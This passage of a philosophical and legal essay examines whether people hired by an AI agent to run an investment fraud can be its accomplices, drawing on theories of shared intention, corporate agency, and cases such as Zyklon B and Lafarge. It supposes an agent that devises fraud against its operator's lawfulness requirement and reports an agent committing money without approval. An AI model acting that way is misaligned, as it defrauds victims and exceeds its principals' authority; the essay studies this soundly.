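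The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave no one with even this kind of fault, and called the result a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine because they understand its behaviour and can control it. But a learning machine keeps changing its behaviour in response to its surroundings, and Matthias thought its makers and operators might be unable, even in principle, to predict what it would do. It would then be unjust to hold them responsible. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

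He was right that nobody can predict these systems in detail, but blame rarely requires that. A man who lets a bull loose in a town can be blamed for the damage without foreseeing which shop it will enter. Operators in 2026 can also read about agents that broke into real companies' systems or spent cryptocurrency without permission, so it is harder for them than it was in 2004 to claim that nobody could have expected such behavior.

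But a careless operator can't be Chloe's or Dev's principal, because they helped with a fraud the operator didn't commit, not with the operator's carelessness. Treating the developer as the principal has the same problem, unless the developer intended the fraud.

Matthias's argument doesn't excuse the two of them either. It applies to people who lack knowledge and control, but Chloe knew what her signature was for and could have refused to sign. But if Dev came to direct the scheme, he would be its principal, and Chloe's papers would assist a human wrongdoer, even if she had never heard of him.

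### Punishing the help itself

A legislature can also make helping an offence whether or not a crime follows. English common law already did this for encouragement but not for assistance. The Law Commission points out that the adult who gave a child a gun could not be guilty of incitement, because he had assisted the child without encouraging him. The Commission had recommended a new offence in an earlier report, partly to fill that gap.

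Parliament created offences of encouraging or assisting crime in the Serious Crime Act 2007. A person commits one if he does something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime and either intends to encourage or assist it, or believes that the crime will happen and that his act will encourage or assist it. The prosecution need not prove that anyone went on to commit the crime.

Of the four approaches, this one probably fits Chloe best. It applies even if her papers are never used, and it requires only belief, so it doesn't matter that she doesn't want the fraud to succeed. The Act also allows for a perpetrator who lacks a guilty mind. The prosecution can then show that the helper would have had the necessary fault if she had done the act herself.

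It is uncertain whether the Act covers help given to an AI agent. It concerns help with offences, and Parliament wrote it for human offenders. A court would have to decide whether something done only by software can count as the conduct of an offence. If Chloe mistakenly thought a human swindler had hired her, she at least had the kind of belief the Act describes.

Ben would probably escape liability, because he suspected a crime but did not believe that one would happen. New York has a broader offence of criminal facilitation, which Kadish discusses. It covers someone who believes he is *probably* helping a person who intends to commit a crime, as long as the help does assist a serious crime. Ben might be guilty of this if a human had hired him, but the statute refers to helping a "person", so it does not fit an AI agent well.

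Yeager would rebuild much of the law of complicity along these lines, treating help as wrong because of the risk it creates or what it reveals about the helper. Chloe's offence would then be the same whether the scheme took $400,000 or nothing. That result is acceptable if she should answer only for what she did, as Capps and Kaiserman believe, but it will seem too lenient to anyone who thinks she shares responsibility for what happened to the 40 investors.

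### What Gardner's and Kutz's accounts imply

Gardner and Kutz wrote about human principals, but their accounts have implications for each description of the AI agent. The table applies both accounts to Chloe, using Kutz's 2007 paper for his.

| The agent's fraud was | Gardner | Kutz |
|---|---|---|
| Neither wrong nor culpable | Chloe is not an accomplice. If the agent used her papers, she helped to cause the losses herself. | Chloe is not an accomplice, because there is no wrong for her to assist. |
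| Wrong but not culpable | Probably the same, because the principal must be a responsible agent. | Chloe is probably an accomplice, even if the agent never used her papers. |
| Wrong and culpable | Chloe is an accomplice if the agent used her papers. | Chloe is an accomplice, even if the agent never used her papers. |

Gardner's account has an unexpected result when the AI is not a responsible agent. Suppose an AI agent plans a poisoning and Chloe knowingly supplies the poison. If the agent can't kill in the sense that a responsible person can, Chloe has nobody else's killing to contribute to, so on Gardner's definition she has killed the victim herself. With a human poisoner, she would have been only an accomplice. This makes some sense, since someone who knowingly loads an automatic gun can hardly say that the gun did the killing. But it means that Chloe's wrong becomes more serious as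 the AI's capacity for responsibility shrinks, though she does the same thing.

Gardner could distinguish an AI that is never responsible for anything, which is more like the drone, from one that is normally responsible but had an excuse on one occasion. The second kind would resemble Bourne's wife, who had reasons and an excuse of her own, and Chloe could be its accomplice.

Kutz's 2007 account is easier to extend to an AI that does wrong without being culpable. Its only requirement for the principal is that the helper doesn't determine the principal's decisions. Kutz had no reason to consider whether software makes decisions in the relevant sense. If software doesn't, his account can't make Chloe complicit on the basis of her unused papers, and she is at most to blame for trying to help bring about a loss.

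His earlier book is more demanding because it requires overlapping intentions. Dev may well think of himself as doing his part in a joint project, but the agent must also have an intention that matches Dev's.

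## Can a person and an AI system share an intention?

Of the four helpers, only Dev might be doing more than helping. He knows about the fraud, wants it to succeed and improves the plan. If the swindler were human and the two had planned the fraud together, Dev could be a co-principal, and the fraud would be his as much as the swindler's. Whether he can be an AI agent's co-principal depends partly on whether the two can have a shared intention, which two or more agents have when they intend to do something together.

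People can coordinate closely without sharing an intention. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) compares Ayesha and Ahmed, who wash the dishes together, with two unsociable people who wash theirs side by side in a cramped kitchen. The second pair may have to coordinate just as closely, if only to stay out of each other's way. A shared intention is whatever the first pair has and the second lacks, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

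### Going to Boston together

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intentions out of the ordinary plans that individuals make. A plan to visit a sister in Boston next month makes a person look for a plane ticket and rules out buying one to Paris. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if they meet five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston, and not only to get there personally.
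2. Each intends the trip to happen partly through the other's intention. This excludes someone who plans to get a companion to Boston by throwing them in the trunk of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans will mesh, meaning that it is possible to carry out both, and that each will respond to what the other does.
4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal. Perhaps the trip would be no fun alone, or one of them needs help boarding the plane, or they have exchanged promises.
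5. All this is out in the open, so that each can know it about the other.

The first condition looks puzzling, because nobody controls what another person does. Bratman answers this with the fourth condition. If each person will carry on as long as the other does, each can be confident that intending the joint trip will help bring it about.

A shared intention coordinates people's actions and planning and gives them a framework for bargaining. The course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* illustrate this with two people who intend to cook dinner together. They prepare the ingredients in the right order, each brings things the other lacks, and when they argue about the menu, they take for granted that they will cook together.

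The two cooks can have different reasons for cooking. So the fact that Dev wants the fraud to succeed for its own sake, while the agent is only pursuing income, doesn't rule out a shared intention. Bratman also offers the five conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so Dev and the agent share an intention if they meet all five, and might still share one in some other way if they don't.

### Owing each other something

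Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend "as a body" to do something, and that a shared intention doesn't consist of personal intentions. Gina and Harry make such a commitment when she asks whether they should go to the library this afternoon and he says "Sure". An explicit agreement isn't always necessary. If Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, they share an intention too.

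On this account, neither party can cancel the commitment alone, and each owes it to the other to play their part. If Harry goes to the cinema instead, Gina has a standing to rebuke him that a passing stranger lacks.

Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from further moral facts, such as promises, and aren't part of the shared intention. He asks what two people who torture someone together could owe each other. He also imagines musicians who have been reading Ayn Rand and can play a string quartet together while insisting that they have no obligations to one another.

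The fraud resembles the torture case, since it would be strange to say that Dev wrongs the agent by backing out. A defender of Gilbert could reply that these obligations aren't moral ones. Burglars complain when their lookout leaves, and the complaint makes sense even though, morally, the lookout should have left sooner.

What an AI agent needs in order to share an intention with Dev depends on which account is right. If shared intention is a matter of planning, the agent must be able to plan with Dev but needn't be answerable to him. If it requires joint commitment, the agent must be able to owe him something. Sending Dev a message complaining that he had missed a deadline wouldn't show that it can, because a library's automatic reminder system can do the same.

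Computer scientists have tried to define commitment precisely enough for machines. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) defines joint commitment in a formal logic of belief, action and time. An engineer could build software that meets a definition like this, but it is doubtful that meeting it would give the software obligations to anyone.

### What the log could show

Suppose investigators recover the complete log of the agent's messages and actions. Dev told the agent that its monthly statements looked amateurish and sent it a better template. The agent adopted the template, asked him to check the next batch, and moved Ben's parcel collections to fit the new mailing dates. The table compares what investigators could learn from a log like this with what would remain uncertain.

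| Condition | What the log could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they defraud the investors | The agent's written plan gives Dev a part and guides its later steps | Whether the plan is an intention or only text that affects later text |
| Each intends this to happen through the other's intention | The agent relies on Dev's willing help instead of tricking him | Whether it regards Dev as having intentions or merely predicts his replies |
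| Their plans mesh, and each responds to the other | The agent reschedules when Dev changes something | Very little |
| Each will continue only if the other does | Whether the agent stops or replaces Dev when he threatens to leave | Why it reacts as it does |
| All this is out in the open | The two have told each other the plan | Whether the agent knows anything, as opposed to storing it |

The third condition is the easiest to check. The fourth also concerns behaviour, and this agent probably fails it, because it devised the scheme before it met Dev and would presumably carry on without him. A human swindler who could easily replace Dev would fail it too, so the failure has nothing to do with the agent being a machine.

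Whether the agent has a mind matters most for the first condition. Bratman offers some support to people who think an agent could meet it. He allows that much of what people intend is only implicit in their dispositions, such as a tendency to be annoyed at having let a partner down. An agent's plan might make it look for means, rule out incompatible options and stay on course for weeks, which is what intentions do on his theory. Semler thinks an intention needn't feel like anything, and someone who agrees could count such a plan as an intention. Keshet would say that the plan means something only to the people who read it.

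Evidence from inside the model might help. *Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview with the philosopher of that name, is about whether language models have internal representations that work like intentions. One mark of such representations would be that they direct what the model does, whereas beliefs represent how things are.

Even if the agent met all five conditions, Dev wouldn't necessarily be its co-principal, because co-principals commit a *wrong* together. An agent with intentions but no moral concepts would do no wrong, so Dev would be the only wrongdoer, like a poacher who hunts with a dog. If the agent could do wrong without being culpable, Dev might be its co-principal. A sane man and an insane man can plan and carry out a killing together, even if only the sane man is to blame.

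### Asking less of the partners

Young children build towers and play games together long before they can reason about what other people think, which suggests that the two leading accounts of shared intention, Gilbert's and Bratman's, demand too much. Pacherie's *Framing Joint Action* argues that Gilbert's account builds in more obligation than shared intention needs and that Bratman's requires too much sophistication. Pacherie's *Intentional joint agency* (2013) proposes a "lite" kind of shared intention based on team reasoning. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks what *we* should do, works out the best combination of actions for everyone in the team, and does their own part.

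An AI agent can work out a division of labour, as this one did when it sent Ben for the parcels and asked Dev to check the statements. But Ben isn't the agent's partner in fraud, so working out who does what isn't enough for a shared intention. Each participant must also identify with the group, and it is hard to say what would show that the agent counts Dev as one of "us" rather than as a resource.

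The theory is also difficult to apply to AI because lowering the intellectual requirements helps a child much more than it helps an AI agent. A child has wants and feelings but a limited grasp of other minds, while an agent may be very good at predicting what Dev will think but have no clear wants of its own.

Strasser (2020), in *From tools to social agents*, instead allows the partners in a joint action to meet different conditions. The human may be a full agent while the machine has only a minimal kind of agency and enough social skill to coordinate. Strasser and Wilby develop the idea in *The AI-Stance*. They treat a machine as fully rational about means but unable to choose or reconsider its ends, which come from its designers or users.

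Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that this creates a problem. If two people make hollandaise sauce but one is cooking at gunpoint, the cooking isn't truly collaborative, because the coerced cook doesn't intend the end. A machine that can't choose its ends seems in a similar position. They conclude that working with a machine is a new type of social interaction, somewhere between using a tool and acting with another person. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) similarly discuss whether future language models might be "junior participants" in joint actions.

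The agent in the investment scheme designed the fraud and recruited Dev, so it is hardly the junior participant. It may also have changed the ends it was given. The operator asked for money earned lawfully. If the agent understood the request and ignored the requirement of lawfulness, it put profit ahead of legality, which looks like a choice between ends. A sceptic could reply that its training had simply made it pursue money more strongly than legality.

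### Partner, tool or part of something larger

Philosophers disagree about whether people and machines can act together. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, accept only a weak partnership, which they call cooperation. It occurs when a human and a machine share a goal and the machine's behaviour goes beyond what its designers anticipated. In their example, a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet keeps taking winding routes through the shade. The scientists are puzzled but let it continue, and months later they discover energy fields in the sunlit areas that would have drained it.

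The rover has helped people discover something, but Schmidt and Loidolt deny that it is a full partner. People must be able to treat a full partner as an end in itself and not just as an instrument, and Schmidt and Loidolt think this probably requires the partner to be conscious.

Their taxonomy fits the scheme badly, because they define cooperation as pursuing a goal the *human* has set. It would also be a weak basis for calling Dev a co-principal, because they use "agent" so broadly that an electric toy car with programmed steering counts as one in a limited sense. A weak partner therefore needn't be anything like a fellow wrongdoer.

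*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency (2025)* defends the opposite verdict. Its argument is that a human and an AI system can together form a collective agent, even though the AI isn't conscious, if they meet three criteria:

- Their goals are aligned.
- Each contributes abilities that the other lacks.
- Their interaction is stable and reliable.

For example, a radiologist and a tumour-detection system may adapt to each other. The radiologist learns when to rely on the system's confidence levels, and the radiologist's feedback improves the system.

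In the paper's account, a component is part of a collective agent only if it is indispensable to how the whole system processes information, not merely useful. This requirement is meant to answer the objection that a scholar who uses Google while writing an article would form a collective agent with Google's servers. Dev probably doesn't meet it, since the AI agent ran the scheme before he arrived.

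Oddly, the account also requires aligned goals to include respect for society's ethical norms. This would mean that a human and an AI system could never form a *criminal* collective agent, however closely they worked together. But human gangs act together without respecting those norms, so the requirement seems to belong in an account of ethical teams rather than teams in general. Even if the pair did count as a single agent that committed the fraud, that would not settle how much of the blame is Dev's.

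Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), argue that AI can't share intentions. They start from the idea that people who act intentionally can say, without observing themselves, why they are doing what they do. In a group, not everyone needs to know the whole plan. A sailor hauling a rope may not know where the ship is heading, but he can defer to the captain, who does.

Zhang and Varshney think this kind of deference is no longer possible if a playwright replaces an actor with an AI tool. The actor understands that they are putting on a play together and knows that the playwright understands this too. The tool produces a performance, but because it isn't conscious, it can't give reasons or respond to them as another person would, so the playwright has only the illusion of a partner.

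This argument is more convincing for a tool that recites lines than for the agent in the scheme. Dev can ask the agent why it needs a second mailbox and get an answer that fits the plan and turns out to be true. Zhang and Varshney would call this a simulation of giving reasons, and say that even a perfect simulation wouldn't be enough. Their view makes consciousness decisive, which Semler disputes, but it does explain why Dev might feel he has a partner when he doesn't.

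### Liability without a partner

Courts may be able to avoid the question when deciding who should pay for a loss. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses Bratman's conditions as a diagnostic tool in tort law, under which victims sue for compensation. Yao doesn't regard AI systems as co-agents and thinks they create only a "functional illusion" of acting together. Yao proposes finding the step in the log where the AI departed from what the human had authorised, then applying rules that courts already use for people who work together.

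One example is a real incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Heyneman chose the goal but not the means. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability may instead fall on the developer, or on whoever deployed the agent, for letting it make a large financial commitment without approval.

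Yao would have a court classify a harmful step by checking the log for four things: whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or actions connects that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. If no chain connects the step to the goal, or the agent was pursuing a new final aim, the agent has drifted from its task. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons his work for his own business, and would hold the developer strictly liable.

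The investment scheme is hard to classify. The fraud was a means of earning money, so it looks like an unauthorised method, as in the Davos case. But it can't have been a means of earning money *lawfully*, so one could also argue that the agent had substituted its own goal.

Dev doesn't fit Yao's scheme of liability well, because it mainly divides liability among users, developers and deployers. The most relevant rule is one Yao cites for human groups. Under an influential American summary of tort law, a person can be liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to another's breach of duty. If the agent has no duties, this rule raises the same difficulty as the criminal law of accomplices. The summary also covers someone who substantially assists a harmful result while breaching a duty of their own. This second rule fits Dev's case better, because he had his own duty not to help cheat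 the investors.

The log would be valuable evidence against him whichever rule applied, because it could show when he learned of the fraud, what he suggested and which suggestions the agent used. The developer or deployer will often control the log and may have something to hide, so Yao would let courts hold missing or incomplete logs against whoever was responsible for keeping them. Nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

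### A "we" with one member

Dev may believe that he and the agent are acting together. He writes "we" in his messages, and the agent uses it in its replies. Schmidt and Loidolt hold that one party's attitude can't create a partnership, because a social relationship needs two participants.

Butterfill describes how people who mistakenly think they share an intention can come to share one. Two people wrongly believe that they already have a single intention, belonging to both of them, to cook dinner. They try to live up to it, other people treat them accordingly, and the mistake begins to shape what they do. But both of them have to try. A baker can have theories about how dough rises, but the dough has no perspective of its own and can't try to live up to them. If the agent is like the dough in this respect, only Dev can try to live up to a shared intention.

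Kutz's two accounts have different implications for Dev. On the book's account, Dev's own participatory intention isn't enough, because the agent's intentions must overlap with it. A Dresden airman who discovered that all the other planes were unmanned and had no intentions would be to blame for his own bombs, but he would have had no fellow airmen to share the raid with. Dev is in the same position if the agent has no intentions.

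The 2007 paper is more permissive. If the agent intends the fraud but doesn't see Dev as a partner, Dev is like Larkin, the lookout the burglars didn't know about. His one-sided intention may be enough to make him an accomplice, though not a co-principal. If the agent intends nothing, Dev is more like a man who hears the wind break glass in a dark shop, mistakes it for burglars, and stands guard for them. That man deserves blame for trying to join a crime, and Dev would also be responsible for any losses his suggestions caused.

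## What does complicity in corporate wrongdoing show about serving an AI?

An employee needn't share an intention with her employer to be complicit in its wrongdoing. If a clerk in a large bank knowingly processes fraudulent loans, most people would call her complicit in the bank's fraud, even if she has never met a director and cares only about her salary. The bank has no mind of its own, and people created it with documents and procedures. If someone can be complicit in what a bank does, perhaps Chloe can be complicit in what an AI agent does, even if the agent isn't the partner Dev takes it for.

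This precedent helps only if the bank itself committed the wrong. If "the bank committed fraud" is just shorthand for "certain directors committed fraud", the clerk is those directors' accomplice, and her case is no different from the getaway driver's.

### A decision that no director supports

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents over and above their members. Part of their case comes from the mathematics of voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should sell a risky investment to pensioners. They agree that it should if, and only if, the product is lawful, the customers understand the risk and the company could afford refunds.

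| | Is it lawful? | Do customers understand the risk? | Could we afford refunds? | Should we sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director thinks the company shouldn't sell the product. But each of the first three questions gets two yes votes, so if the directors vote on those questions and the company then applies its policy, it will sell the product.

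If the company followed the majority on every issue, it would be committed both to selling the product and to not selling it. To be consistent, it has to overrule the majority on at least one issue. As List explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a group's view on an issue can't in general be a simple function, such as the majority, of its members' views on that issue. The members' views still determine the group's view, but less directly, and the group can end up with a view that no member holds.

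Suppose the product is in fact unlawful and ruins the people who buy it. The first director got the law right but was outvoted, and the other two made an honest mistake. A clerk who knows that the product is unlawful posts the brochures anyway. If none of the directors is to blame, the company is the clerk's only possible principal. This is as close as ordinary business comes to Chloe's situation.

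In a real boardroom, however, three directors who all opposed a sale would surely notice that they agreed. They chose the procedure and could change it, so letting the sale go ahead would be careless at best. The example is more convincing if separate committees answer the three questions and never share their answers.

List's other argument is that if nobody can make sense of a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit. The argument doesn't apply to every collection of people. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent doesn't help to explain what they do, and when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers.

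Animals are agents but aren't fit to be held responsible, so List, following his work with Pettit, adds three conditions for responsibility. The agent must be able to judge what is right or wrong and act on that judgment, it must have the information to do so, and it must control its choices. He thinks a company can meet the first condition through its procedures, such as an ethics committee whose rulings bind the managers. Outsiders can then object to what the company does and get a reasoned answer. Pettit calls such a company "conversable".

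This view has the most practical appeal in disasters like that of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts didn't hold anyone as responsible as the deaths seemed to warrant. Blaming the company itself would fill that gap. List warns that the gap alone doesn't justify blaming the company, since nobody blames a hurricane for the damage it does.

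### From companies to AI

List suggests that a company is already a kind of AI system, with people in place of electronics. If a company can be fit to be held responsible, he sees no reason in principle why a computer system couldn't be. In 2021, he thought that AI systems commonly pursued goals but were still far from making moral judgments.

List also denies that the people behind an AI system must always be responsible for what it does. Parents help to shape their children, but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. In List's view, people are responsible for an AI system's acts only to the extent that they knowingly and willingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Chloe did none of these things. She is more like a company official who knowingly acts on the firm's behalf, whom he includes among those responsible in the parallel case of corporations.

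List cites Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), who argue that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. If only individuals can be responsible, the blame for the ferry disaster is whatever the individuals involved deserve, even if it adds up to less than the deaths seem to call for. On that view, the clerk with the brochures has no principal unless some director is at fault, and neither does Chloe.

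One can also accept that companies are responsible but deny that this tells us much about AI. A company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its staff can. When a customer complains that a bank has cheated her, somebody at the bank reads the letter and sees that she is right. List replies that it matters only whether the company responds to reasons, not how it does so. An AI system would simply need a different mechanism.

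That reply shows that a responsible AI system is conceivable, but companies don't provide evidence that one could work without people, because every company that has understood it was doing wrong had people in it who could understand that. List himself points out that people *constitute* a company, whereas they typically only *cause* an AI system to exist. An AI system is therefore more clearly separate from the people around it than a company is, but it also has no members to supply it with moral understanding.

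If designers fixed everything an AI system wants, it might be excused, as a person might be if someone had secretly manipulated their desires. This excuse is much weaker for a company, because its aims come from people who have aims of their own and can revise the company's.

### How employees become complicit

Employees can be complicit in the same ways as burglars and bank robbers. The clerk contributes to the bank's fraud by processing the loans. A manager who adopts the bank's goals and sees her work as her part in reaching them has what Kutz calls a participatory intention. But many employees of a large organisation contribute very little and don't care about its goals, and some dislike them.

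*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) argues for a different explanation, which is that a person may be complicit because his professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. Its example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who investigated corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He could have said that he was fighting crime, and he may have wanted to see himself as an honest judge with no part in the SS's wrongs, but his role didn't allow him to be one.

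A court that punishes a camp officer for killing without authorisation treats authorised killing as lawful. Morgen could do his job scrupulously, and even save some prisoners by doing it, but he would still be treating authorised killing as lawful.

Something similar could happen in the investment scheme. Suppose the AI agent hires an accountant to make sure that Ben doesn't steal from the parcels. She knows where the money comes from, dislikes the fraud and does her work honestly. But she is protecting stolen money from Ben, so she can't truthfully see herself as merely preventing theft.

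This explanation may require less of the AI than one based on shared intention, because the accountant's mistake is about her own job. But it still requires principles that define the job, and it is debatable whether a fraud run by software has principles or only instructions. The explanation also fits long-serving staff better than it fits Chloe, who signs some papers for a stranger and holds no position.

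### What courts have required

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that distributed the poison gas Zyklon B. The gas was meant to kill lice, but the SS used it to murder people in concentration camps. According to the law report, *The Zyklon B Case*, the prosecution charged the men with supplying the gas "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used".

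Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his deputy, and Joachim Drosihn was the senior technician. Weinbacher had full authority to act for Tesch while Tesch travelled, which could be 200 days a year. All three denied knowing about the murders, and Drosihn's lawyer also argued that he had nothing to do with supplying the gas. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn. According to an exhibition by Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), nobody could prove that Drosihn had any influence over the sales, and he went back to the firm as a partner after the trial.

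The witnesses against Tesch described him in two different ways. A former bookkeeper said he had seen a report in which Tesch recommended using the gas on people as one would on vermin, and offered to train SS men to do it. A former stenographer said Tesch had told her the gas was being used on people and had seemed as horrified as she was. Tesch resembles Dev in the bookkeeper's account, because he improves the plan, but in the stenographer's he is more like Chloe, who knows what is happening and keeps supplying. The charge covered both accounts, since it required that Tesch knew how the gas was being used, not that he approved.

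Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses couldn't be a war crime unless the product was necessarily intended for killing people. That argument would also protect Chloe, since company papers have many honest uses, but she knows what this customer wants them for.

In *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy* (2009), a federal appeals court in New York applied the purpose test, which Chloe might not meet, to a Canadian oil company. Sudanese plaintiffs alleged that the company had helped their government commit atrocities around its oilfields. The court held that they had to show that the company acted with the *purpose* of helping the abuses, and they lost because they couldn't.

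French courts have been stricter with Lafarge, a cement company that paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war. In 2021 France's highest criminal court considered whether investigators could pursue the company for complicity in crimes against humanity. According to Eurojust's summary, *French case no. 19-87.367*, the court held that knowingly paying millions of dollars to a purely criminal organisation is enough for complicity. The court treated Lafarge's wish to stay in business as a motive, irrelevant to whether it had the necessary intent. UNODC, the United Nations crime office, notes in its account of the ruling that an accomplice doesn't have to belong to the criminal organisation.

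That investigation was still open when a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals on a separate charge, financing terrorism, on 13 April 2026. In its statement on the judgment, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) put the payments to three armed groups at €5,593,897. It accepted that the defendants didn't share the groups' ideology, but said the offence didn't require this, and they knew where the money was going. The court fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum, and sentenced its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. It also fined Lafarge and four former executives €4.57 million, payable jointly, for breaching sanctions.

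The defendants had claimed that the armed groups extorted the money. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the presiding judge rejected this claim because the company was free to close the factory and had gained from the payments. For example, the payments bought passes for its trucks and staff and helped keep out Turkish competitors.

The business law firm Gide exaggerates in *Jugement Lafarge* (2026) when it complains that the court reduced the mental element of the offence to nothing. Prosecutors still had to prove that the defendants knew who would receive the money, a standard Ana would not meet.

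All the defendants appealed, so the convictions aren't final. On 26 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris released Lafont and his former deputy, Christian Herrault, under judicial supervision until the case is heard again. The court did not rule on their guilt.

Financing terrorism is also an offence in its own right, and Gide notes that it doesn't require an attack. The conviction is therefore closer to England's separate offences of assisting crime than to complicity. French judges hadn't yet tried the complicity charge, which does depend on somebody else's crime.

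These cases support the view that knowledge can be enough to make Chloe liable, but they are weaker precedents for complicity with something that isn't human. The SS and Islamic State consisted of people, and neither court convicted anyone as an accomplice of his own company. Tesch's firm wasn't a defendant, and the Paris court held Lafarge guilty through the acts of its representatives. For Chloe to be the AI agent's accomplice, her guilt would instead have to derive from the agent's own wrong.

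The clerk with the brochures is a better match, but her case depends on a theory that courts have only partly adopted. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that a group's responsibility isn't reducible to that of its members, and that this supports making companies criminally liable. A court that convicts a company only because one of its representatives did wrong doesn't have to accept that the company's responsibility is irreducible.

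### Refusing and paying

A company can't act unless people act for it. If everyone at Lafarge had refused to arrange the payments, the armed groups would have received nothing. Employees together can stop almost anything their company does, which is one reason to expect a lot from them. The AI agent, by contrast, could write to investors and move their money by itself. It needed people for the mailbox, the parcels and the signatures, so by refusing they could obstruct those parts of the scheme, but not the rest.

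Employees can also refuse together because they know one another, and they may have a union or a compliance office to complain to. Chloe can't join Ben in refusing because she doesn't know he exists. If she thinks the scheme is wrong, she can tell the agent, which already has the plan, or try to find an operator whose name she may never have heard.

On the other hand, working for a wrongdoer doesn't always make someone an accomplice, even when the work is essential. The people who made Lafarge's cement kept the factory going, and without the factory there would have been no reason to pay anyone. But the defendants were executives, security managers and intermediaries, not factory workers. Eleven former employees were among those who brought the original complaint. Workers told the court about snipers and kidnappings, and said they were threatened with dismissal if they stayed at home. Chloe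 doesn't have the same excuse, because nobody threatened her.

A company also has money to pay fines, officers who can be questioned and a legal personality that lets victims sue it. The AI agent has none of these, so the 40 investors would have to recover their $400,000 from the operator, the developer or the people the agent hired. That makes it tempting to blame the helpers for more than their share, only because they can be sued.

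List wants regulators to prevent this. He would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. Assets or insurance might back that responsibility. Where a system can't be made into a responsible agent, he suggests making its owner or operator liable for any harm, even if they weren't at fault. He also cites a 2017 European Parliament report recommending that the European Commission explore a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

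*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. This seems right about blame but less so about compensation. An insurer can repay the investors even though it did nothing wrong, and the payment wouldn't make the insurer, or anyone else, Chloe's principal.

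### Groups with human and AI members

Companies increasingly use AI agents for work that employees used to do, so it is becoming less realistic to consider only human organisations and lone machines. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox imagines a future Boeing in which many of the engineers, managers and quality inspectors are AI agents. He assumes these agents can't grasp moral matters and asks whether the company as a whole could still be to blame.

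He thinks it could, because the remaining humans could supply the moral understanding. But the company must have been able to apply that understanding to the particular act, which requires people in the right positions. Suppose an AI agent at an investment firm writes false statements to customers. The firm had a chance to recognise the lie if a compliance officer has to approve each statement, but not if the only humans left work in the canteen, however honest they are.

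Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group of their own, so blaming them as a group may not avoid the problem. The left-handed employees of a company don't form an agent, because they share no goals or actions apart from the company's. Replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI systems wouldn't change that.

The same is true of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, who have nothing in common except the AI agent that hired them. It is doubtful that the four of them and the AI form a group agent. Even if they do, Chloe's knowledge that the fraud is wrong cannot affect the AI's decisions, so by Storrs-Fox's test the group probably isn't culpable. Dev has more influence, since the AI takes his suggestions into account. If he could have persuaded it not to commit the fraud, the group might be to blame, but largely because of him.

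Storrs-Fox hopes that mixed groups can close some responsibility gaps, because the whole group can answer for what its AI members do. He would therefore often require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of such groups. That rule would be meant to prevent an agent from devising its own fraud and hiring strangers to run its errands.

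## How complicit are gig workers hired by AI agents?

AI agents can already hire strangers to run errands. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents post a task, choose a worker and pay for the result. Someone who takes a job there could end up in Ana's or Ben's position.

Suppose the agent behind the investment scheme uses RentAHuman to hire Ana. Under the site's setup instructions, an agent can register itself or link to a human operator. It can then search workers' profiles by skill, location and price, or post a task and wait for applications. The post describes the errand, the fee and the proof required. The platform holds Ana's fee in escrow until the hirer approves the work. She rents the mailbox and sends a photo of the receipt. According to Heise's *Rent a human*, the site pays workers only once the agent is satisfied with their proof. A person can also supervise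 and approve the payments (Parolari, 2026, *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*), but the process can run without one.

### Many workers and few jobs

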